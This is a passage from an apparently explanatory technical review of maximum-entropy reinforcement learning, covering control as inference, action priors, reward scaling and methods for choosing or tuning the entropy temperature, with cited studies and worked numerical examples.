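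The policy gradient in this result includes the entropy of later steps. Many policy-gradient algorithms instead add a bonus for entropy at the current step only, ignoring how an action affects entropy at later steps. They therefore don't follow the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective.

Schulman and colleagues also replaced the maximum in a standard deep Q-learning program with two versions of the soft value. One added an entropy bonus and the other subtracted the KL divergence from a uniform policy. The two differ only by a constant at each step, yet the entropy version did slightly better than the standard program and the KL version did worse. A positive constant at every step rewards an agent for making the game last longer, so they concluded that the apparent benefit of entropy might come from this constant. The experiment had only two runs per game, which is too few to show whether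 they are right.

### Diffusion policies

Recent work replaces the Gaussian policy with a diffusion model, which can represent action distributions with several separate peaks. A diffusion policy starts from a simple initial value and turns it into an action through a series of small steps, each adding a learned adjustment and random noise. The −α ln π term in the critic's target is then hard to compute, because many paths can lead to the same action and finding its probability would require summing over all of them.

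Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, replace the entropy with a lower bound. They choose the process so that, with no learned pushes, it produces uniformly random actions. For d action dimensions, each ranging from −1 to 1, the bound then becomes

H(π) ≥ d ln 2 − E[ ½ ∫ ‖u‖² ]

Here u is the learned push, and the integral runs over the steps that generate the action. The first term is the entropy of a uniform distribution over all allowed actions. The second measures how hard the policy pushes away from that distribution. The bound can underestimate the entropy because its second term counts every change to the paths, including changes that leave the final distribution of actions the same. The bound becomes exact when the process matches exp(Q/α) with the least possible push. Until then, the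 critic may undervalue states where the policy's entropy exceeds the bound.

Other methods approximate the entropy instead. According to Thilges and colleagues, one fits a mixture of Gaussians to sampled actions, and another uses numerical integration with 500 actions per state.

Their own method still aims for exp(Q/α), but it trains the pushes by regression on the gradient of Q, without passing gradients back through every diffusion step. On a simulated humanoid, a round of training updates took 1.1 seconds with either 16 or 128 diffusion steps. Minimising the KL divergence by backpropagation took 11.4 seconds with 16 steps and 82.1 with 128, and a fast Gaussian method took 1.0. Generating experience still took longer with 128 steps than with 16, at 13.1 seconds against 10.0.

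Performance gains varied across the 63 environments in the main comparison. The diffusion policy clearly beat all the alternatives on a difficult set of humanoid tasks, but it performed about the same as the Gaussian method on tabletop manipulation. On another set of humanoid locomotion tasks, the Gaussian method was slightly ahead until Thilges and colleagues made the diffusion policy less random at evaluation by sampling 16 actions and taking the one with the highest Q-value. Performance also dropped sharply when training didn't limit how far each update could change the policy. A more flexible policy can therefore help with the maximum-entropy objective, but the best results in some tasks still depended on reducing randomness after training.

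### The critic re-examined

In November 2026, Kleuker and colleagues tested whether the usual way of training the critic is best. They kept the policy objective fixed and compared soft actor-critic with six variants on fourteen tasks, in about 27,000 training runs. They sampled each variant's settings at random from a region around a configuration tuned for the standard algorithm, rather than tuning each variant separately.

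Some variants learned advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. This improved neither performance nor robustness to the choice of settings. Learning advantages directly might seem easier because a softmax policy depends only on differences between Q-values.

Other variants used the rewards and entropy from several consecutive steps in each target, rather than one. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, training such a critic on sequences from a replay buffer worked best, with the highest peak score on five. When one configuration had to be used for all seven tasks, its performance fell 13.8% below its peak, compared with 17.5% for standard soft actor-critic and 37.9% for PPO, a popular policy-gradient method. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, no variant improved on the standard algorithm.

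The successful variant is harder to justify from the soft Bellman equation than the one-step version. Its stored sequences contain actions chosen by older policies, which bias its estimate of the current policy's value. Kleuker and colleagues deliberately left this bias uncorrected. They attribute the improvement to the combination of changes, because the variant also used larger batches and a different update schedule, and longer sequences didn't help within the range they tested. Training remained stable even though the targets kept the entropy term at every step, which earlier researchers had found destabilising.

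## The assumed link between reward and probability, and the assumed action prior

The derivation of the maximum-entropy objective assumed that a step is optimal with probability exp(r/α) and that every available action has the same prior weight. Levine admits that the exponential might look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" but defends it on the grounds that it leads to a posterior with a natural form. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes it as a "mathematical trick" that makes the log-probability of optimality equal to the reward. Later work often adopts it without argument. For example, *Multimodal MPC via Bayesian Set Optimization for Dynamic Manipulation* (2026) simply refers to the "standard exponentiated-utility construction".

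### Other links between reward and probability

Suppose the probability of optimality is f(r) for some other increasing function f. The KL calculation works as before, with ln f(r) in place of r/α, and the best policy maximises

E[ Σ ( ln f(r(s_t, a_t)) − ln π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

The agent therefore behaves like a maximum-entropy agent with a temperature of 1 and a reward of ln f(r). With the exponential link, ln f(r) is the original reward divided by α. The entropy term is the same for every f because it comes from the policy's log-probability.

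In the one-or-ten example, the exponential link with α = 1 gives a 57.5% probability of going right. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−r)) makes the left trajectory optimal with probability 0.88 and each of the others with probability 0.5, which raises the probability of going right to 85.0%. A link that counts a trajectory as optimal only if its reward is above 1 gives 0%. Lowering that threshold to −1 gives 90.9%, since all eleven trajectories then count equally.

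*Variational Inference MPC for Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2019) shows that several planning algorithms differ mainly in the function f that links reward to probability. Each algorithm samples many action sequences, weights them by f(total reward) and uses the weighted samples to decide where to sample next. An exponential f gives a method close to model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which is common in robotics. A threshold f gives the cross-entropy method, which keeps only the best samples. A linear f and a rank-based f each give another known algorithm.

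The threshold in the cross-entropy method is hard to interpret as a probability of being optimal. *Stein Variational Model Predictive Control* (2020) explains that the algorithm resets the threshold for each batch so that a chosen fraction of the samples passes. The same action sequence can therefore count as optimal in one batch but not in the next.

The exponential is a good choice when the aim is to maximise total reward. Conditioning on optimality at every step multiplies the values of f along a trajectory, and exponentials are the only increasing functions that make this product depend on total reward alone. If the probability of optimality were the reward itself, two steps with rewards of 0.5 each would have a joint probability of 0.25, while steps with rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 would have 0.18 despite their higher total. But this argument assumes the goal of maximising total reward, so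 it can't independently support that goal, and it works equally well for every value of α.

The choice of link can greatly affect performance. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, studied an agent choosing among four slot machines whose average payouts drift and whose individual payouts are noisy. The agent infers what each machine's hidden average would be if all its future rewards were optimal, then plays the machine with the highest inferred value. With a logistic link and several approximations, the agent's average loss relative to the best choices was 39.2 in the main test, compared with 59.5 for an agent that never explored and 163.8 for one using the exponential link.

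Piray attributes the failure to payout noise cancelling out of the exponential calculation, which leaves the agent unable to distinguish a drifting machine from a noisy one. The size of the exploration bonus could also be a cause, because the exponential version adds 20 times the variance of its prediction to each machine's estimated value, with no adjustable temperature. A standard exploration rule that also ignores the difference between drift and noise lost only 41.4 after Piray tuned its constant. The experiment shows that changing the link changes behaviour, but a tuned temperature might have closed much of the gap.

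### Maximising success and conditioning on it

An older approach makes the probability of success proportional to reward. Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* traces it to research on influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and utilities. Researchers replaced the utility with a "success event" whose probability was proportional to it. Toussaint and Storkey's *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes* (2006) extended the idea to problems with rewards at many steps.

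They first rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They then imagine that the process stops at a random step T, with probability (1 − γ)γ^T, and that only the reward at that step counts. That reward is the probability of success. Averaging over the possible stopping times gives

P(success | π) = (1 − γ) V(s_1)

where V is the ordinary discounted value of policy π. The policy that makes success most likely is therefore the one with the highest expected return, and there is no entropy bonus. The random stopping time is essential to this result. Toussaint notes that conditioning on reward at every step does not reproduce expected return, even after a logarithmic transformation.

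Toussaint and Storkey treat the policy as a parameter and choose its value to maximise the probability of success. Control as inference instead treats the actions as hidden variables and calculates which ones were likely, given success. The two approaches can favour different actions. For example, most people who arrive at work on time may have come by car because most people drive, even if the train is more punctual.

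The table below compares the two questions in the one-or-ten example and in the earlier choice between a certain reward of 1 and an even gamble on +2 or −4. The exponential link uses α = 1. The proportional link sets the probability of success to (r + 4)/6, which is 0 for the worst reward and 1 for the best. Conditioning starts with equal weight on every action.

| Link | Calculation | Probability of going right | Probability of gambling |
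|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Maximise the probability of success | 0% | 100% |
| Exponential | Condition on success and infer actions | 57.5% | 57.7% |
| Proportional | Maximise the probability of success | 0% | 0% |
| Proportional | Condition on success and infer actions | 87.0% | 37.5% |

The preference for the room with more actions appears only when one conditions on success, whichever link is used. The link determines how a maximiser treats risk. An exponential link makes the maximiser risk-sensitive, as *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control as Rao-Blackwellized Markovian Score Climbing* (2023) also points out. Only maximisation with a proportional link recovers the ordinary objective.

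Conditioning can still be a step towards maximisation. Toussaint and Storkey use expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between inferring hidden variables and updating parameters. In its standard form, each round conditions on success under the current policy and makes the resulting action probabilities the new policy. If an agent at the fork starts with even odds and uses the proportional link from the table, each round multiplies the odds of going left by 1.5. The probability of going left is 60% after one round and 98% after ten. As in Rawlik and colleagues' repeated calculation, the preference for randomness disappears because each new policy becomes the starting point for the next round.

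In their experiments, Toussaint and Storkey used a faster update that always picks the action with the highest probability of success. When the calculations are exact, this is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard way of solving a known decision process. In a maze of 100 by 100 cells with unreliable movement, it found the same policy as two standard methods in every state the agent was reasonably likely to visit.

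Levine criticises a related group of methods that treat reward as a probability and fit a policy to reward-weighted samples. If actions −1 and +1 both earn a high reward and action 0 earns a low one, a single-peaked policy fitted to these samples will centre on 0, the worst choice. He exempts Toussaint and Storkey's method, which does maximise expected reward. *Sampling-Based Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport* (Pacelli, Ratheesh and Theodorou, 2026) describes a similar error with exponential weights, where MPPI can average the routes on either side of an obstacle and steer a robot into it. The problem therefore comes from averaging separate good options, whichever link between reward and probability supplies the weights.

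### What the optimality variable adds

The probability that O_t marks an action as "optimal" depends only on the action's reward, not on whether a better action was available. If the best action in some state has a reward of −10 and α = 1, it is "optimal" with probability of about 0.00005. Subtracting another 1 from every reward divides all such probabilities by about 2.72 but changes no decision in a problem of fixed length.

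Levine's version without the variable O_t gives the same answers, because the calculation always conditions on O_t = 1 and never uses the probability of O_t = 0. He calls the choice between the two versions a notational convenience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the inference as computation, not statistical inference. The variable mainly lets algorithms written for real observations run on a control problem.

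The optimality variable matters more when a method also uses O_t = 0. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (Kobayashi and Yoshizawa, 2021) trains a robot's policy to move towards the trajectories inferred from optimality and away from those inferred from non-optimality. The probability of non-optimality is one minus an exponential, so the constant subtracted from the rewards now affects the result. The correct constant depends on the highest achievable value, which is generally unknown. The paper multiplies the training objective by a factor that cancels the constant, so even here the final update doesn't depend on an actual probability of being optimal.

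O_t could also stand for a real event, such as a robot not dropping a cup during step t. If the probability of this event is 0.99, the reward is log 0.99, about −0.01, and has a definite scale. Levine suggests that interpreting rewards as log-probabilities of events might make them easier to design. The designer would still have to decide whether the robot should maximise the probability of not dropping the cup or act as robots probably did in the runs where they didn't drop it.

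### The action prior as part of the reward

The other assumption concerns how likely each action was before conditioning. Let p(a | s) be this action prior. Keeping it in the KL calculation gives the objective

E[ Σ ( r(s_t, a_t) + α ln p(a_t | s_t) − α ln π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

A non-uniform prior therefore has the same effect as adding α ln p(a | s) to the reward. The last two terms sum to −α times the KL divergence from the prior to the policy, KL(π ‖ p). *What Information Buys in Active Inference* writes the objective this way, as expected reward with a penalty for departing from the prior.

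Levine concludes that assuming a uniform prior loses no generality, since the reward can absorb any other prior. This is correct at a fixed temperature α. Suppose two actions earn the same reward and have prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent takes the first action 90% of the time at every temperature. Under a uniform prior, an extra reward of ln 9, or about 2.20, for the first action gives the same result at α = 1. But if α falls to 0.1 and the extra reward stays the same, the agent takes the first action practically every time. A designer who absorbs the prior into the reward therefore has to recalculate the extra reward whenever the temperature changes.

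A "uniform" prior is also ambiguous when states have different numbers of actions. The 57.5% probability of going right came from giving every action a weight of 1. A prior that sums to one in each state instead gives the single action on the left a probability of 1 and each of the ten on the right a probability of 1/10. With α = 1 and a prior of ½ for each direction at the fork, the total weight is ½e² = 3.69 for going left and 0.5 for going right, so the probability of going right falls to 11.9%.

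The normalised prior subtracts α ln 10 from the objective for each action taken in the right-hand room, which cancels the largest entropy bonus available there. Blumenthal and colleagues give every action the same prior probability, so the prior adds only a constant at each step. This is possible only if every state has the same number of actions. Otherwise, maximising entropy and staying close to a uniform policy are different objectives.

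### Action labels and coordinates

Normalising the prior removes the advantage of the larger room, but the result still depends on how the designer divides the choices into actions. Suppose the designer replaces the fork with eleven buttons, one for each complete trajectory, and keeps each trajectory's reward the same. A uniform prior over the buttons gives each a probability of 1/11, and the probability of ending up on the right returns to 57.5%.

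The same thing can happen within a single state. If two actions have equal Q-values, the maximum-entropy policy takes each half the time. If the programmer then gives one of them nine labels, all with the same effect, the policy spreads its probability evenly over ten labels, and the relabelled action's share rises from 50% to 90%. The other action would need α ln 9 more reward to restore even odds. Under the ordinary objective, duplicate labels don't affect the best achievable return.

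The designer can correct this by dividing the original action's prior probability among its nine labels. That requires knowing which labels are duplicates, which is often unclear. For example, steering left by 10 degrees and by 11 degrees may have nearly the same effect, but counting them as two actions instead of one changes how much probability the agent gives to turning left.

With continuous actions, units and coordinates take the place of labels, because the entropy, −∫ p(a) ln p(a) da, depends on how one measures a. A steering angle spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian has entropy ln 2, or 0.69. The same distribution measured in degrees has entropy 4.74. A linear change of units adds the same amount to every policy's entropy, here 4.05 per step, so it doesn't affect comparisons between policies when the number of steps is fixed.

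A nonlinear change of action coordinates can alter the policy itself. Suppose a robot can move at any speed from 0 to 1 metre per second and all speeds have the same Q-value. If the action is the speed, the maximum-entropy policy chooses uniformly, and the robot goes faster than half a metre per second 50% of the time. If the action is the square of the speed, which is proportional to kinetic energy, the policy is uniform over the squared speed, and the robot exceeds half a metre per second 75% of the time. For new coordinates g(a), the entropy changes by the average of ln |g′(a)|. Since ln |g′(a)| depends on the action when g is nonlinear, it works like an additional reward.

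KL divergence from a prior avoids this problem if the designer converts the prior to the new coordinates along with the policy. A prior that is uniform over speed then remains the same distribution when the robot's software uses squared speed instead. The designer still has to decide which quantity should be uniform, but the choice is explicit. A uniform prior also needs bounds, because no probability distribution is uniform over an unlimited range.

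The KL penalty has a related limitation, since it ignores the distance between actions. Pacelli and colleagues blame this for the averaging that steers a robot into an obstacle. Their alternative moves candidate plans towards nearby low-cost ones, using a measure of how far probability has to move. In their tests on navigation, manipulation and walking, it succeeded more often than MPPI and the cross-entropy method. The benefit depends on a useful measure of distance between plans, which is another modelling choice.

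### Priors that carry information

Despite these problems, a prior can be useful when it represents something known about the task. Toussaint notes that the usual cost of control effort translates into a prior over control signals. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with variance σ², the term α ln p(u) equals −αu²/(2σ²) plus a constant. This is the quadratic effort cost common in engineering. An engineer who knows how heavily to penalise large motor commands can choose σ² to match, given α.

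A prior can also represent existing behaviour that is worth preserving. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa use the policy that generated the data as the prior, such as an earlier version of the policy they are training. Levine describes methods that limit the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one at each update. Each update then solves a maximum-entropy problem with the old policy as the prior, although the overall aim is still to maximise ordinary reward. A pretrained language model can also serve as the prior when further training should change it only gradually.

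An informative prior can also be wrong. An action with a prior probability of 0.001 needs about 6.9α more reward than its only alternative to become equally likely, and an action with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. When all actions have the same Q-value, the policy equals the prior, so a designer can check a prior by asking whether the agent should behave that way in this case. A designer can easily defend a prior that makes a robot choose small motor commands, but not one that makes it favour an action because a programmer gave it nine labels.

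## Who sets the reward scale and the temperature

Once a designer has chosen the link between reward and probability and the action prior, the temperature α is the one number left to set in the maximum-entropy objective. The designer also chooses the units of the reward, which might look like a second free number. But multiplying every reward by a positive number k gives

E[ Σ ( k r(s_t, a_t) − α ln π(a_t | s_t) ) ] = k × E[ Σ ( r(s_t, a_t) − (α/k) ln π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

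The factor k in front of the right-hand side doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by k has the same effect as dividing α by k. In the one-or-ten example with α = 1, doubling the reward for going left from 2 to 4 lowers the probability of going right from 57.5% to 15.5%, as does halving α.

If rewards are in dollars and α is 3, a designer who switches to cents has to raise α to 300 to keep the same policy. The two settings are exactly equivalent for the objective but only approximately equivalent when training neural networks, because larger rewards also enlarge the critic's errors and can disturb training.

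### Why preferences don't determine the scale

A person's preferences don't determine the right reward scale. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, assigns each outcome a number called its utility, so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Preferences determine these numbers only up to a positive scale and a shift. If u represents someone's preferences, so does a × u + b for any positive a and any b, because its expected value is a times the expected value of u, plus b, which ranks all gambles in the same order.

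Suppose someone prefers the outcome on the left of the fork to the outcome on the right, and considers a third outcome as good as a coin toss between the two. Utilities of 2, 0 and 1 fit these preferences, but so do 200, 0 and 100, or 0.02, 0 and 0.01. With α = 1, a maximum-entropy agent goes right 57.5% of the time with the first set, practically never with the second and 90.7% of the time with the third. Asking the person about more outcomes and gambles wouldn't help choose a scale, because every answer would fit all three equally well. The shift b doesn't affect the agent's choices here.

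A designer could instead set α by deciding how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Someone who is indifferent between a certain reward of 2 and choosing uniformly at random among ten actions with zero reward has an α of 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. But the designer can't derive this value from the utilities of outcomes, and the ordinary objective sets it to zero.

Designers also need a criterion from outside the objective to choose the temperature α, because the largest α available would always give the highest maximum-entropy score. In the one-or-ten example, the best achievable score rises from 2.86 at α = 1 to 24.2 at α = 10, while the expected reward falls from 0.85 to 0.22.

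### Tuning the reward scale

In the first soft actor-critic paper, Haarnoja and colleagues set α to 1 and adjusted the reward scale. They found it to be the only setting that needed tuning, and they tuned it separately for each simulated robot:

| Simulated robot | Action dimensions | Reward scale | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 3 to 8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Humanoid (Gym version) | 17 | 20 | 0.05 |
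| Humanoid (rllab version) | 21 | 10 | 0.1 |

Tests on the four-legged Ant showed the effect of changing the reward scale. When the rewards were too small, the policy stayed nearly uniform and performed much worse because it failed to exploit the reward. When they were too large, the agent learned quickly at first, but its policy soon became almost deterministic and, without enough exploration, settled on a poor solution. An intermediate scale gave faster learning and better final performance.

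Haarnoja and colleagues measured performance by total reward, without the entropy bonus, so they chose the temperature in the maximum-entropy objective by how well the agent did on the ordinary one. They set α to 0.2 for Ant because that value helped the agent learn to collect reward. It isn't an estimate of how much randomness is worth.

### Replacing the temperature with a target entropy

A fixed temperature is hard to choose even for a single task, because the size of the rewards changes as the policy improves. Later in 2018, Haarnoja and a larger group of colleagues proposed a way to adjust it automatically in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). They stated the problem as

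maximise E[ Σ r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E[ −ln π(a_t | s_t) ] ≥ H̄ at every step t

The target entropy, H̄, applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random elsewhere. In this formulation, the agent maximises only reward, subject to the entropy constraint.

The temperature reappears when one solves the problem. At the last step, the standard method adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier α ≥ 0:

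L(π, α) = E[r] + α ( H(π) − H̄ )

Here H(π) is the policy's average entropy. For any fixed α, the term −αH̄ doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises L is the maximum-entropy policy with temperature α. The correct α is the one that makes this maximum as small as possible. Because the policy already maximises L, a small change in α affects the maximum only through the factor multiplying the brackets, and the slope is H(π) − H̄. Gradient descent with a small step size η therefore gives

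α ← α − η ( H(π) − H̄ )

The temperature falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. The same argument applies to the earlier steps, working backwards, with the soft Q-value in place of the last reward. The program estimates H(π) by sampling actions from the current policy, and it adjusts α once after each update of the critic and the actor. The exact solution has a separate α for every step of an episode, but the program uses one for all steps. The convergence theory also assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, so the support for the practical version comes from experiments.

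Consider a state with two actions whose Q-values are 2 and 0, and a target entropy of 0.5. At α = 1 the policy's entropy is only 0.37, so α rises to 1.44, where the agent takes the better action 80% of the time. If the designer multiplies the rewards by 100, α settles at 144 and the policy stays the same, so with a target entropy the policy doesn't depend on the units of the reward.

Tuning the temperature to meet an entropy target also changes how the agent responds to the size of the rewards. Suppose the target makes the agent take the worse of two actions 20% of the time in some state. It will do so whether the mistake loses 2 units of reward or 200, while with a fixed temperature it would make the larger mistake less often. If the target applies to the average entropy across states, the agent can act more randomly where mistakes lose less reward, but multiplying all the rewards in a task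 by the same factor still has no effect on the policy.

In tests on simulated robots, the group compared automatic adjustment with temperatures tuned separately for each environment. Automatic adjustment worked well in every environment, and the group concluded that it effectively removes the need to tune the temperature. They also trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real-world time. Searching over reward scales on a physical robot would mean repeating the training, including the falls, for each candidate value.

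### Choosing the target

The designer still has to choose H̄. For continuous actions, the usual value is minus the number of action dimensions, such as −6 for HalfCheetah, which has six. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* lists this value alongside settings such as the learning rate, and the derivation of the update for α works equally well with any other achievable target. Murphy calls the target a hyperparameter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rule and adds that safety-critical systems may need a more conservative target.

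The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, so a target of −1 per dimension is achievable. It is the entropy of a uniform choice from an interval of length 1/e, about 0.37, or of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If actions range from −1 to 1, that interval covers 18% of the range, which is a plausible amount of noise for a robot that is still learning. But the effect of the rule depends on the units of the action, because entropy does. A target of −1 lets a steering angle vary over about 21 degrees if the program measures it in radians, but only 0.37 degrees if it uses degrees.

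The customary target can also fail when actions do range from −1 to 1. *FastDSAC* (2026) compares targets of −61 and 0 on a simulated basketball task with 61 action dimensions. With the customary −61, some runs came close to the best performance, but others got stuck at returns of around 300, and the average was about 650. The paper attributes this to a rapid loss of randomness before the agent had found a way to coordinate its whole body. A target of 0, which corresponds to choosing uniformly from half the range of each action, did better. Each setting had only three runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

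For discrete actions, designers often set the target entropy to a fraction of its maximum, which is ln n for n actions. According to *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026), a fraction of 0.5 works in most environments. But in a shooting task with 300 actions, that target equals the entropy of choosing evenly among about 17 actions, which is too imprecise for good play. The automatic update kept α high enough to meet the target, and the entropy bonus overwhelmed the reward. The task needed a fraction of 0.1 or 0.2, equivalent to choosing evenly among two or three actions.

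Other researchers have changed the form of the target. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a target standard deviation, which is easier to interpret than a target entropy. The standard deviation of a normal distribution determines its entropy, so the designer is still making the same choice. Kleuker and colleagues lower the target entropy during training, which makes the policy less random over time but requires the designer to choose a schedule instead of a single number.

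### Temperature tied to errors in the value estimates

In VIREL, Fellows and colleagues connect the temperature to how wrong the agent's Q-values are. The Bellman error is the difference between a Q-value and the reward plus the discounted Q-value at the next step. Their temperature is

ε = (c/2) × (squared Bellman error)

where c is a positive constant, and their policy is a softmax of Q/ε. If the error reaches zero, the Q-values are those of the best ordinary policy and the softmax becomes deterministic. Until then the agent keeps exploring. The Q-values contain no entropy bonus, so the right-hand room in the one-or-ten example would still be worth 0.

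This criterion comes from the ordinary objective, because Fellows and colleagues wanted a method that explores during learning and ends with the policy that maximises expected reward. The criterion determines what the final temperature should be, but the temperature during learning depends on c, which they describe as arbitrary.

The constant also hides a problem with units. Suppose the Q-values are 2 and 0, the squared error is 4 and c = 1. The temperature is then 2, and the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the Q-values by 10 but the squared error by 100. The temperature rises to 200, and the agent takes the better action only 52% of the time. Larger rewards make this agent more random, the opposite of what happens at a fixed temperature.

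In their experiments, Fellows and colleagues multiplied the temperature by approximately (1 − γ) divided by the average reward. They found that performance was poor and unstable without this factor. Its inverse is roughly the size of a typical Q-value, so the factor cancels the extra power of the reward and restores the 73% in the example. However, the average reward changes when the designer adds a constant to every reward, even in tasks of fixed length, where the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

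Fellows and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one with the adaptive temperature and one that gave entropy a constant weight in the policy update, with five runs each. Both clearly outperformed soft actor-critic on the simulated Ant and Humanoid, so the adaptive temperature can't explain the whole improvement. On simple tasks, all the methods did about equally well. Both versions leave entropy out of the value of future states, and Fellows and colleagues suspected that including it is what makes soft actor-critic sensitive to its temperature.

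### An annealing schedule from thermodynamics

Annealing means starting with a high temperature and lowering it gradually. Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, derive a schedule from the physics of systems that someone changes at a finite speed. If the change is infinitely slow, the work it takes depends only on the start and end points. A faster change takes extra work, and the amount depends on the route. In their analogy, an agent pays a similar cost when the temperature falls faster than its policy can adapt, and the best schedule minimises

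∫ ζ × ( rate of change of 1/α )² dt

The friction ζ measures how much rewards fluctuate around their mean and how long the fluctuations last. For fixed start and end temperatures and a fixed duration, the solution increases 1/α at a rate proportional to 1/√ζ. The temperature therefore falls more slowly when rewards fluctuate more.

Adamczyk and colleagues compared the schedule with the automatic update based on target entropy and with constant temperatures of 0.05 and 0.2, running each method five times on the Humanoid-v5 simulation. The schedule outperformed the automatic update, and its temperatures varied less between runs. The automatic update first cut the temperature so quickly that the policy became nearly deterministic, then raised it again. The comparison covers only one task in any depth, and Adamczyk and colleagues tried several settings of their own method but used the default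 learning rate for α in the automatic update.

The physics determines the shape of the schedule but not its start, end or speed. Adamczyk and colleagues started at a temperature of 0.2, the best of five values for the underlying algorithm, and aimed for one near zero, where the maximum-entropy objective becomes the ordinary one. They also set the speed by hand, although speeds from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ gave similar results. Under the formula above, changing the units of the reward requires only a matching change in the starting temperature. Their pseudocode multiplies each increase in 1/α by an extra factor of α, so in that version the speed also depends on the units of the reward.

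### Temperature scaled to disagreement between runs

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce agents that behave very differently, even when both collect similar rewards. This makes it hard to tell whether a change to the reward function improved an agent or whether one run was simply luckier. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, choose the temperature to limit these differences. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the Q-values from two runs, they set the temperature in state s to

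α(s) = max( α_min, largest |Q₁(s, a) − Q₂(s, a)| / κ )

and prove that the KL divergence between the two softmax policies is then at most 2κ. The logarithm of the ratio between the policies' probabilities for any action has two parts. One is the difference between the Q-values divided by α, and the other is the difference between the soft values divided by α. Neither can exceed κ in size, so their sum can't exceed 2κ.

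Suppose one run estimates Q-values of 2 and 0 for two actions, and the other estimates 0 and 2. At α = 0.1, the runs choose opposite actions almost every time, and the divergence between their policies is about 20. Setting κ = 0.5 raises the temperature to 4 and reduces the divergence to 0.12, well below the guaranteed limit of 1. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would multiply both the disagreement and the temperature by 10, leaving the policies unchanged. The designer chooses κ, which has no units of reward and limits how far apart two runs' policies may be.

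The criterion comes from the practical needs of people who train and debug agents, but it isn't sufficient. Hussing and colleagues point out that an algorithm that always produced the same constant policy would be perfectly consistent, so the designer must also consider return. High temperatures are also risky. In a small test where the stored data covered only some of the possible actions, soft actor-critic learned the right behaviour at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.15 its broader policy relied on value estimates for actions missing from the data, and training collapsed.

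A single run has no access to the Q-values of other runs, so the practical method uses the disagreement between the run's own two critics. It sets the temperature by dividing a high-end estimate of that disagreement by the number of action dimensions and a tuned constant k, which plays the role of κ. On 18 simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, the method reduced the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude, with little loss of return when k was well chosen. Reducing the divergence to its lowest level lowered the return by about 5% with a base algorithm designed to handle unfamiliar actions, and by more than 10% with a version of soft actor-critic. At that level of divergence, a fixed temperature gave a mean return about 7% lower than the adaptive one.

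The best k depends on the algorithm and the task, and Hussing and colleagues recommend starting with the largest value that noticeably reduces the divergence. The method also needs a minimum temperature. Early in a task with rare rewards, both critics may estimate similar values near zero even though the agent has learned nothing. Without a minimum, the agent would then stop exploring. Hussing and colleagues set this minimum with the automatic update from 2018, so wherever the critics' estimates are close, the temperature again depends on the target entropy.

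## Three different quantities called temperature

Three different quantities called "temperature" appear in softmax formulas. One is the control temperature α. Researchers who model human behaviour use another to describe how consistently people choose, and users of language models set a third when they generate text. The three can be interchangeable in an isolated decision, but over several steps they can change behaviour in opposite directions.

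The control temperature α multiplies entropy in the objective that training maximises. The designer sets it directly or through a target entropy. Because α is part of a goal, observing the agent cannot show it to be false, but tests can show that it works badly, for example if another value leads to more reward. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the softmax policy and the entropy bonus from axioms about consistent choice, and finds that no such axioms determine the temperature.

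The Boltzmann-rationality coefficient β belongs to an observer's model of someone else's choices:

π(a | s) = exp( β Q\*(s, a) ) / Σ exp( β Q\*(s, a′) )

Here Q\* is the Q-value under the best policy, with no entropy bonus. A higher β means more consistent choices, so β acts as an inverse temperature. The person choosing need not value randomness, since the formula can describe mistakes.

The observer estimates β from data, which can also provide evidence against an estimate. Suppose the rewards in the one-or-ten example are dollars, and someone goes right on 12 visits out of 100. Those choices are about 760 times as likely under β = 1 as under β = 0.5. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) likewise compares temperatures between 0.1 and 5 by the log-likelihood of the choices. The comparison requires a known reward scale. If the observer has to infer the rewards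 too, a β of 1 with a gap of 2 between the options fits the choices exactly as well as a β of 2 with a gap of 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore sets its temperature to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units.

The decoding temperature T_dec changes how a program samples from a finished model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The program divides the logits by T_dec before applying softmax. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T_dec and rescaling the results to sum to one. The operation therefore works on any policy with known action probabilities, including one from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

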